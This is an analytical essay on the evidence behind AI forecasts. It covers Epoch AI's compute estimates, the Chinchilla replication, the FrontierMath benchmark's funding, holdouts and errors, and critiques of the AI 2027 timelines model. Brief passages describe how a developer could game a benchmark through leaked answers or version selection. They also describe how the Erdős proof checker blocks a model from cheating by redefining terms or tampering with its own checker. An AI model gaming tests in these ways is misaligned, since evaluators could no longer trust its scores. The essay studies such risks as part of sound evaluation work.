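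Most comparisons are less impressive. The model's output was between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch had for comparison. Epoch had tuned the model on those same figures after finding larger errors, so the range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Early on, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building. Epoch also estimates that the database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

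Epoch has used this method to contradict a company in public. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, his company xAI's data centre in Memphis, had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* quotes Epoch's reply that the site lacked the cooling to run its chips at full power. The article puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW and reports that Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW by May.

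By mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, a securities filing by the company implied at least 830 MW for the computers. Epoch's count of cooling equipment supported about 850 MW, and its count of power equipment about 900 MW. In August, Epoch AI put the figure at 946 MW. If the May forecast of 1 GW meant the computers alone, it was at least three months too early. If it meant the whole site, including cooling, it was about right, since Epoch's usual multiplier of 1.4 gives about 1.16 GW in June. A resolution rule written in advance would have specified which meaning applied.

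### Rebuilding DeepMind's data from a chart

Epoch's researchers have had to check an influential result without access to its data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

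They reached this conclusion by three methods, one of which fitted a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as parameters ($N$) and training tokens ($D$) increase, at rates set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

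Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit at Epoch. They took the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper that showed each training run as a coloured dot. The file stored the chart as drawing instructions, so they could read each dot's exact position and work out the run's model size and compute. They matched the dot's colour to the scale beside the chart to get the loss to within about 0.01. One axis had no tick marks, so they assumed each label was centred on its value. They recovered 245 runs and left five outliers out of the main fit.

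DeepMind's published formula fitted these points badly. It also came with an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. (Their printed multiplication, 240 × 2,116, actually comes to about 508,000, which doesn't affect the argument.)

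There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The unrounded value remained in comments in the paper's source file. The fitting program had also averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made it stop before finding the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the critique came out.

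The faulty formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. By the rule $C\approx6ND$, a developer who followed the faulty advice would have used the same compute to train a model just over half the size on nearly twice the data. DeepMind's main conclusion still held, but other people had already used the bad numbers. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a web article on the replication, names several cases, including a study of carbon emissions and a popular blog post about running out of training data.

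Others have since checked the replication. A blog post also called *Chinchilla scaling* (2024) extracted the points again from the original PDF and published its code and data. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, built software to decode such charts automatically and reproduced the correction to the confidence interval.

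The error went uncorrected for two years, and its discovery depended on how DeepMind happened to save a chart. With a table of the training runs, anyone could have refitted the formula directly. Even with that data, outsiders would have needed either the code or an honest answer from DeepMind to learn why the program stopped early.

### Who pays Epoch

Epoch AI publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that is a major funder of AI forecasting. Its nine grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Together, the nine grants make up about 96% of the total value of donations listed with an amount. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, Epoch would probably have to shrink drastically, and Epoch's staff must know that.

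Epoch also works for some of the companies it tracks. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned model evaluations, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch uses to test models, including OpenAI's. Other clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital, the British government and the European Union's AI Office. Epoch does not disclose what any of these clients pay.

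Epoch holds some semiconductor and AI shares in a diversified portfolio, reasoning that they would gain most in scenarios where its work matters most. These holdings give Epoch a small financial stake in optimism about AI while it estimates chip companies' sales.

When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It prefers work it can release publicly, but makes exceptions, for example when advising governments on sensitive topics. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. These commitments are useful, but they cover what Epoch publishes, so a client can still influence which projects Epoch takes on.

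Some evidence suggests that Epoch doesn't treat clients more gently. xAI hired Epoch in 2025, a few months before Epoch contradicted Musk about Colossus 2. Epoch also wrote a joint report with Google DeepMind in 2024 or 2025, around the time it was correcting the company's Chinchilla paper. Two cases can't rule out subtler influence, such as criticism that Epoch decided not to write.

### What a sceptic can recheck

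If readers suspect that Epoch exaggerates the growth of compute because its main donor worries about fast AI progress, they can check. They can redo the arithmetic for Llama 2-70B in a minute, drop all estimates based on benchmark scores, and redraw the trend. Epoch records which method it used for each model, which makes this easier. It also warns researchers not to use the benchmark-based estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

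Fairly large errors in the compute estimates would change the trend only modestly. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases 3,125-fold in five years. If every recent estimate were 2.2 times too high and all the early ones were correct, the real increase would be about 1,420-fold, or 4.3-fold a year, which is still within Epoch's published range.

Errors matter more for individual models. The European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ FLOP as a threshold for regulation. The list from mid-2025 has 33 models that Epoch believed to be above this threshold, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. An outsider with the same public information would struggle to do better, because only the companies have the missing information.

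Secrecy also complicates forecasts made from the database. Epoch AI's *Model counts* extrapolates current trends to predict about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate. If companies become more secretive, the count could fall short of the forecast even if they train as many of these models as predicted. Whether the forecast proves right would also depend largely on Epoch's own estimates, although anyone can inspect and dispute the entries.

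People outside Epoch use its data, but their work is not always an independent check on it. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum debate about the causes of AI progress, one side defends a paper that tries to explain Epoch's estimates and so takes them as its starting point rather than testing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reuses Epoch's work on data centres, to which its author had contributed.

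Donors most obviously influence which databases exist. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million specifically for the public data centre tracker, which Epoch had already started. Sentinel Bio has given $165,000 to track AI models in biology, and Epoch now has a separate database of them. Most of the other databases cover chips, companies and benchmark scores. One covers surveys of how people use AI, but none tracks projects that businesses abandoned because AI wasn't good enough. A sceptic about AI progress might have funded a database of those projects first.

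## FrontierMath, a test paid for by a company it measures

Forecasters mostly use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, since training compute only measures how much work went into it. A benchmark score often decides whether a forecast was right. Suppose someone gave a 70% chance that OpenAI's model o3 would score at least 20% on FrontierMath. The forecast's squared error would be 0.09 if the question's writer relied on OpenAI's reported score of about 25%, but 0.49 if they relied on Epoch AI's later measurement of about 10%.

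FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch launched in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a computer can check, and that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The original set grew to 300 problems in three tiers, from undergraduate level to early research. In mid-2025 Epoch added 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4.

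### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned the 300 original problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it can't show the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI received both the problems and the solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back.

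Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and its score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. That day Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch didn't mention in the acknowledgment that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers. It explained this only in January 2025, during what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

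The launch announcement on Epoch's website still has its original date of November 8, 2024, but it now includes the thanks to OpenAI and a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch didn't yet have permission to name OpenAI on that date, so it must have added both later. (The statement still contains an unfinished version number, "XX-XX-25".) Someone reading the page today could easily conclude that Epoch disclosed everything from the start.

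Epoch's defence is partly that hundreds of expert-written problems are expensive. It says it approached several funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical help. It admits it handled the contributors badly. The contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder who had also worked on the Chinchilla correction, said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

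Critics thought the contributors had been wronged whatever the scores were. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most apparently believed that only Epoch would use them. Some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models. This objection seems right to me, and no later test result can answer it, because it concerns what people knew when they agreed to do the work.

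Critics also pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If OpenAI can run the test privately, it can try dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, without breaking its promise not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders can't check that denial or whether OpenAI kept its promise. Some critics demanded a written promise, which would have been easier to enforce but would not have solved this problem. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

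### What a holdout set can detect

Those problems form a holdout set. A model that has memorised answers should do better on the problems whose answers its developer has than on the held-out ones. If it does about equally well on both, memorisation probably isn't contributing much to its score.

In October 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems of Tier 4. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of these problems with their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once. These were five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%).

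This rules out wholesale memorisation, since a model that had learned all 28 answers would have solved far more than three of those problems, but it rules out little else. If eight solved problems were spread at random over the 48, five or more would be in the held-out group 18% of the time. A standard 95% interval for OpenAI's advantage on the problems it could see runs from −37 to +7 percentage points. Two of the three solutions could therefore have come from leaked answers undetected, since seven percentage points is about two problems out of 28.

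Epoch later repeated the comparison with newer OpenAI models:

| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, solution held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly concludes that the GPT-5.2 Pro result shows "no evidence of over-fitting", since the model scored higher on the held-out problems than on the 28 that OpenAI has seen. But with 15 problems solved, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier. If so, a model could gain from leaked answers to the other 28 and still score lower on them. A better test would use another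 company's model, such as Google's Gemini, as a control. If Gemini also scores higher on the held-out problems, the question is whether the OpenAI model's score drops less than Gemini's on the problems OpenAI has seen.

The results for Tiers 1–3 are more useful, because those tiers have more problems and Epoch chose the withheld solutions at random. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the direction a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* correctly calls the difference statistically insignificant, but my rough 95% interval runs from −5 to +25 points, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or a fairly large one.

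OpenAI also has the questions for those 53 problems, and could pay mathematicians to answer them. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are safer, but Epoch has sometimes tested OpenAI's models through the ChatGPT website, which sends the questions to OpenAI's computers. Epoch evidently takes this kind of risk seriously, since it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security".

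A holdout set also doesn't guard against a developer picking the version of a model that scores best on the visible problems. If that version really is better at this style of problem, it will do better on the held-out ones too. The score would then accurately reflect performance on FrontierMath, but it could mislead a forecaster who took it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

### Two scores for o3

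Epoch published its own test of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model and the benchmark had changed between the two tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have let the model do more computing per question, or used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

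The change in the benchmark can't explain the whole gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed every newer problem, it would have scored 16% on Epoch's set, or 12% if ten of the 45 were problems that Epoch had since made public and removed from the test. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, the rest of the gap must come from the model or the way OpenAI ran it. OpenAI's figure may well be accurate for a system that its customers couldn't use.

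A forecasting question therefore needs to specify who runs the test, which version of the problems they use, and how many attempts and how much computing power the model gets. Epoch also changed its own settings in November 2025, when it raised its token limit tenfold because more models were reaching it.

xAI's money and computing credits didn't buy a flattering score either. Epoch published a result of 2% on Tier 4 for the company's model Grok 4. Network and other technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong.

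### Errors in 42% of the problems

Before launching FrontierMath, Epoch asked mathematicians to review a random sample of problems a second time. They found errors in about one problem in 20. At that rate, the full set of 350 would contain 17 or 18 faulty problems.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That is more than eight times what the early review suggested, although the two reviews may have counted different things as errors.

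OpenAI helped bring this about. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then screened the problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and mathematicians reviewed the results problem by problem. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI. The news report calls the audit independent, but this overstates its independence, because Epoch was checking its own test, with help from two models of the kind the test measures, under an arrangement with OpenAI, which owns most of the problems.

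The corrections don't seem to have favoured OpenAI over its competitors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems with other companies without permission, so Anthropic presumably reached the top without access to them.

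OpenAI and Anthropic share an interest in higher scores for AI, and the audit's method may have slightly favored them. A model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the official one. If the model and the mathematician have made the same mistake, the mistake goes unnoticed and the model gets credit for a wrong answer. I expect few such cases, but the mathematicians would have had to look for them separately.

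For forecasters, the errors had put a hidden ceiling on the scores. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, so a perfect model might have scored as little as 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 50%. Someone who saw scores level off after that could have concluded that AI progress in mathematics was slowing, when the models were actually running out of problems with correct answers. (The true ceiling was probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes guess what the author of a faulty problem meant.)

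### Secrecy hides mistakes too

Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath secret because answers posted online would end up in models' training data, but this also stops outsiders from checking the secret problems for mistakes. Only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. In early 2025 an outside reader spent about five minutes on the first sample problem and saw that one of its formulas made no sense. The problem had been public for four months, and nobody seems to have reported the mistake before. The problem's author agreed that the formula was wrong and Epoch fixed it, though the author thought models had interpreted it as intended.

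Epoch corrected another public problem in January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, which wasn't the problem the author had intended.

For most of the other problems, OpenAI was the only outside organisation with both the questions and the answers. It had a good reason to look for errors that lowered its scores, and it found some. Competitors and independent mathematicians could not check these problems in the same way. OpenAI's access was a conflict of interest, but it was also the closest the secret problems came to outside review.

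Secrecy doesn't fully protect a test from existing answers either. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other Tier 4 problems, found that earlier models had solved them with valid but unintended numerical shortcuts. Readers who can't see the problems have to rely on accounts like these to judge what a score means.

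One compromise is to test models on new problems and publish the problems soon afterwards. Another is First Proof, a project whose contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof's second round, in which 30 expert referees assessed 39 proofs by four AI systems. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees could judge originality and clarity as well as correctness, but somebody has to recruit them again for every new set of models.

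### Public problems with no answers to leak

In September 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath Erdős, which uses problems that nobody has solved. They come from a collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about them, picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. The benchmark counts 68 problems, although these are really 68 conjectures drawn from 65 of Erdős's problems. (One problem, about colouring the plane, appears as three conjectures, at most one of which can be true.)

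Each problem is a conjecture that a model has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There is no answer key that could contain errors or leak, so Epoch can publish all the problems, and every company has the same access to them.

The checking program, called Comparator, is designed to guard against cheating by the model. It first confirms that the model has proved exactly the published conjecture and hasn't redefined a term to make it trivial. It then checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, it replays the proof in a separate, isolated copy of Lean, so the model can't pass by tampering with its own copy.

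Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and that the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more, each at a cost above the benchmark's $300 limit. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

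Epoch reports the extra solutions separately and keeps the score at 3%. Counting every problem solved at least once would have raised it to 7%. Both figures would be true, much like the two scores for o3, but here readers can see the budget and the failures behind each one. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A fixed public list of problems prevents this selective reporting, at least in the official run.

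The method has drawbacks. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A score of 3% may therefore considerably understate what GPT-6 Astra can do in ordinary mathematics. The test also can't rank the four models that scored zero.

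Each conjecture also has to be translated into Lean correctly, because a mistranslated one could be much easier than the original. Fifty of the translations come from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind, and AI produced the other 18. Bloom checked those 18, but Epoch warns that errors may remain and is looking for more experts to review them. All the translations are public, so outsiders can find mistakes without asking Epoch or OpenAI for access.

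A problem may also be called "open" only because the person keeping the list doesn't know of a solution. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) describes how an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing answers online. Bloom's choice of well-studied problems makes such an oversight less likely. But once people publish solutions to these 68 problems, later models will learn them in training. Epoch therefore plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved at their training cutoffs.

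The benchmark also depends heavily on one person's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's, and whole fields of mathematics are missing. Most of what AI forecasters want to measure, such as how well a model plans an experiment or runs a software project, cannot be checked with anything like a Lean proof, so testers still have to choose between hiding the answers and letting outsiders verify them.

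## The AI 2027 timeline model and its outside critics

Forecasters who agree about today's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about the future, because each has to choose a rule for extending the scores. AI 2027, a scenario published online in April 2025, shows how much can depend on that rule. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it and added five appendices of supporting research and the code for a simulation of when AI would take over coding. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit that raises money from donors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks.

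The year in the title was earlier than the authors' median forecasts at publication. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, co-author Eli Lifland said 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but a long tail of late dates made their medians later. A footnote mentioned the difference, and in November 2025 they added a fuller note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

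### From 15 minutes to ten years of work

In *Timelines Forecast*, the AI 2027 appendix on dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) try to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. Their simpler method extends METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate (here 80%).

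The simulation starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each forecaster then guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's target is about 10 doublings from the starting point and Lifland's is about 16.

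The simulation also needs a doubling time. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months when it counted only models from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. The doubling time could then stay constant (exponential growth), shrink by 10% with each doubling (superexponential growth) or lengthen by 10% (subexponential growth). Lifland gave these possibilities probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic 50%, 40% and 10%.

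The program then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have new models before the public does. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. In Lifland's central case, AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives.

Most of these inputs are ranges. The program draws a value from each range, calculates a date and repeats the process thousands of times. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

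### A curve that reaches infinity after 45 months

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the appendix, after reading the model's roughly 300 lines of code. The critique focused on the model's use of superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic had described this growth only in words, so titotal derived an equation for it.

Suppose the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later doubling takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is a geometric series:

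$$T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]=\frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-\alpha)^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $T_0/\alpha$. With $T_0=4.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon, $t$ months after the start, is

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

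It becomes infinite at $t=45$, which is December 2028 if the count starts in March 2025. After that the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in $T_0/\alpha$, so the date of infinity is the same wherever the curve starts. The table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's target, before any speed-up from AI research:

| Starting horizon | Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
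|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. Starting the model there delays the ten-year target by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by 8 months if doubling times shrink.

Another reader had already tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full program. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulations without superexponential growth took much longer. Lifland at first cited the later median as evidence that the model did respond to its starting point, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

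In December 2025, the team gave a better answer in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, and each earlier doubling took longer by the same proportion, the doubling at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take about 159 years. This answers the nanosecond test, but the published program made no such adjustment.

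It also leaves METR's measurement with little influence on the superexponential forecasts. If the true horizon in early 2025 had been a quarter of what METR measured, the forecast date for the ten-year target would move by nine months with a constant doubling time but by only a month and a half with a shrinking one. When titotal complained that the program treated 15 minutes as exact, the team replied that adding uncertainty wouldn't change the result much. That is true of the superexponential simulations, and their insensitivity to the measurement is part of the problem.

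The 10% reduction in each doubling time matters far more. The projected time horizon would become infinite after 56 months if each doubling took 8% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less. The April program used 10% in every superexponential run.

### Bugs and mismatches

To test how the model accounts for AI speeding up research, titotal ran the simulation backwards. The multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022–2024 made algorithms improve 3–30% faster.

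The team later traced the problem to a bug, whereas titotal had attributed it to an unjustified equation. Lifland had meant the gain from AI to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 (a multiplier of 1.1) to 7.5 (a multiplier of 8.5). At the halfway point, the gain would be $\sqrt{0.1\times7.5}\approx0.87$ and the multiplier 1.87. The program instead applied the steady growth to the whole multiplier, which gave $\sqrt{1.1\times8.5}\approx3.06$. The mistake brought the median forward by about nine months.

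This bug came to light only when someone ran the model into the past, where the answer was roughly known. Comparing the write-up with the code wouldn't have revealed it, because Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the rate of progress rises exponentially from its starting value to its final value, and the faulty program did just that.

The correction also weakened one of titotal's arguments. Titotal had criticized the superexponential curve because it fit METR's past data badly in the uncorrected model. With the bug fixed, that curve fits much better, and the exponential one fits the earliest models worse. The team admits that the good fit is mostly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

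Lifland prefers a more complicated method called "benchmarks and gaps". It predicts when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, then adds time for the remaining obstacles. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and gets a date in 2026. But titotal found no such curve in the program, which draws the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, which titotal at first overlooked and then acknowledged. A careful reader could have noticed that the ranges didn't match the curve, but many would have assumed that the curve produced the forecast.

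The S-shaped curve also depended on a guess about its ceiling, which Lifland and Jurkovic set at about 2.0, with the best human's score at 1.5. They wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from about 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the best human's score.

The team removed one of its arguments for superexponential growth because the evidence it cited counted against such growth. AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which the team had taken as a sign of accelerating progress. But shrinking release delays make public results improve faster than the models inside the companies do.

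### The graph that didn't come from the model

AI 2027's website illustrated the forecast with a curve rising through METR's data points. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When titotal asked about the curve, Lifland confirmed that the simulation hadn't produced it and that it was only meant to give a rough idea of the model.

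By then the team had used the timeline model to interpret new results. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging, had said that OpenAI's latest models landed "on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo was more careful and said it was "way too early to call".

titotal could see that the graph's doubling times didn't shrink by a constant percentage, but couldn't find out why because the graph's code wasn't in the public files. Months later the team found that someone had programmed each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon, rather than each doubling of the horizon, to get 15% easier.

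The mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. The error therefore made new results look like weaker evidence for an early date than the correct curve would have. That makes a deliberate attempt to mislead unlikely, but for several months readers were comparing new AI models with a forecast that no timeline model had produced.

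### Does growth have to be faster than exponential?

The team conceded most of these points but defended its assumption of superexponential growth. Its main argument is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can't reach in a finite time. METR's researchers made a similar point in their original paper. The team also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting slightly better at planning and correcting mistakes.

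Titotal doubted that this holds for current AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Another physicist, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, called superexponential trends "unphysical".

Even if the infinity argument is right, it doesn't give a date, because horizons could double at a steady rate for another ten years before the curve bends upwards. Lifland told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about how long a horizon full automation of coding would need.

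Past data don't determine the curve's shape either. To show this, titotal fitted two curves that matched METR's 11 data points about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

Lifland therefore relied on intuition. To try to keep the desired answer from influencing it, Lifland first estimated how hard it is to progress between tasks of various lengths, then worked out what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling of task length is 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If either rate applied from the start and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the length of task AI can handle would become infinite after 64 months at 7%, or 15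 months at 30%. Lifland chose 8% as the central value for the team's next model, partly because 30% fitted past progress badly.

The larger disagreement is about whether anyone should use such a model. In titotal's view, people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor good data behind it, and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that some decisions require a view on timing. Someone considering law school, for example, is betting that lawyers will still have careers in ten years, whether or not they put a number on it. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable for a forecaster who knows which parts of the model are guesses, but less convincing for a reader who sees a graph with a narrow peak and doesn't know that someone chose its width.

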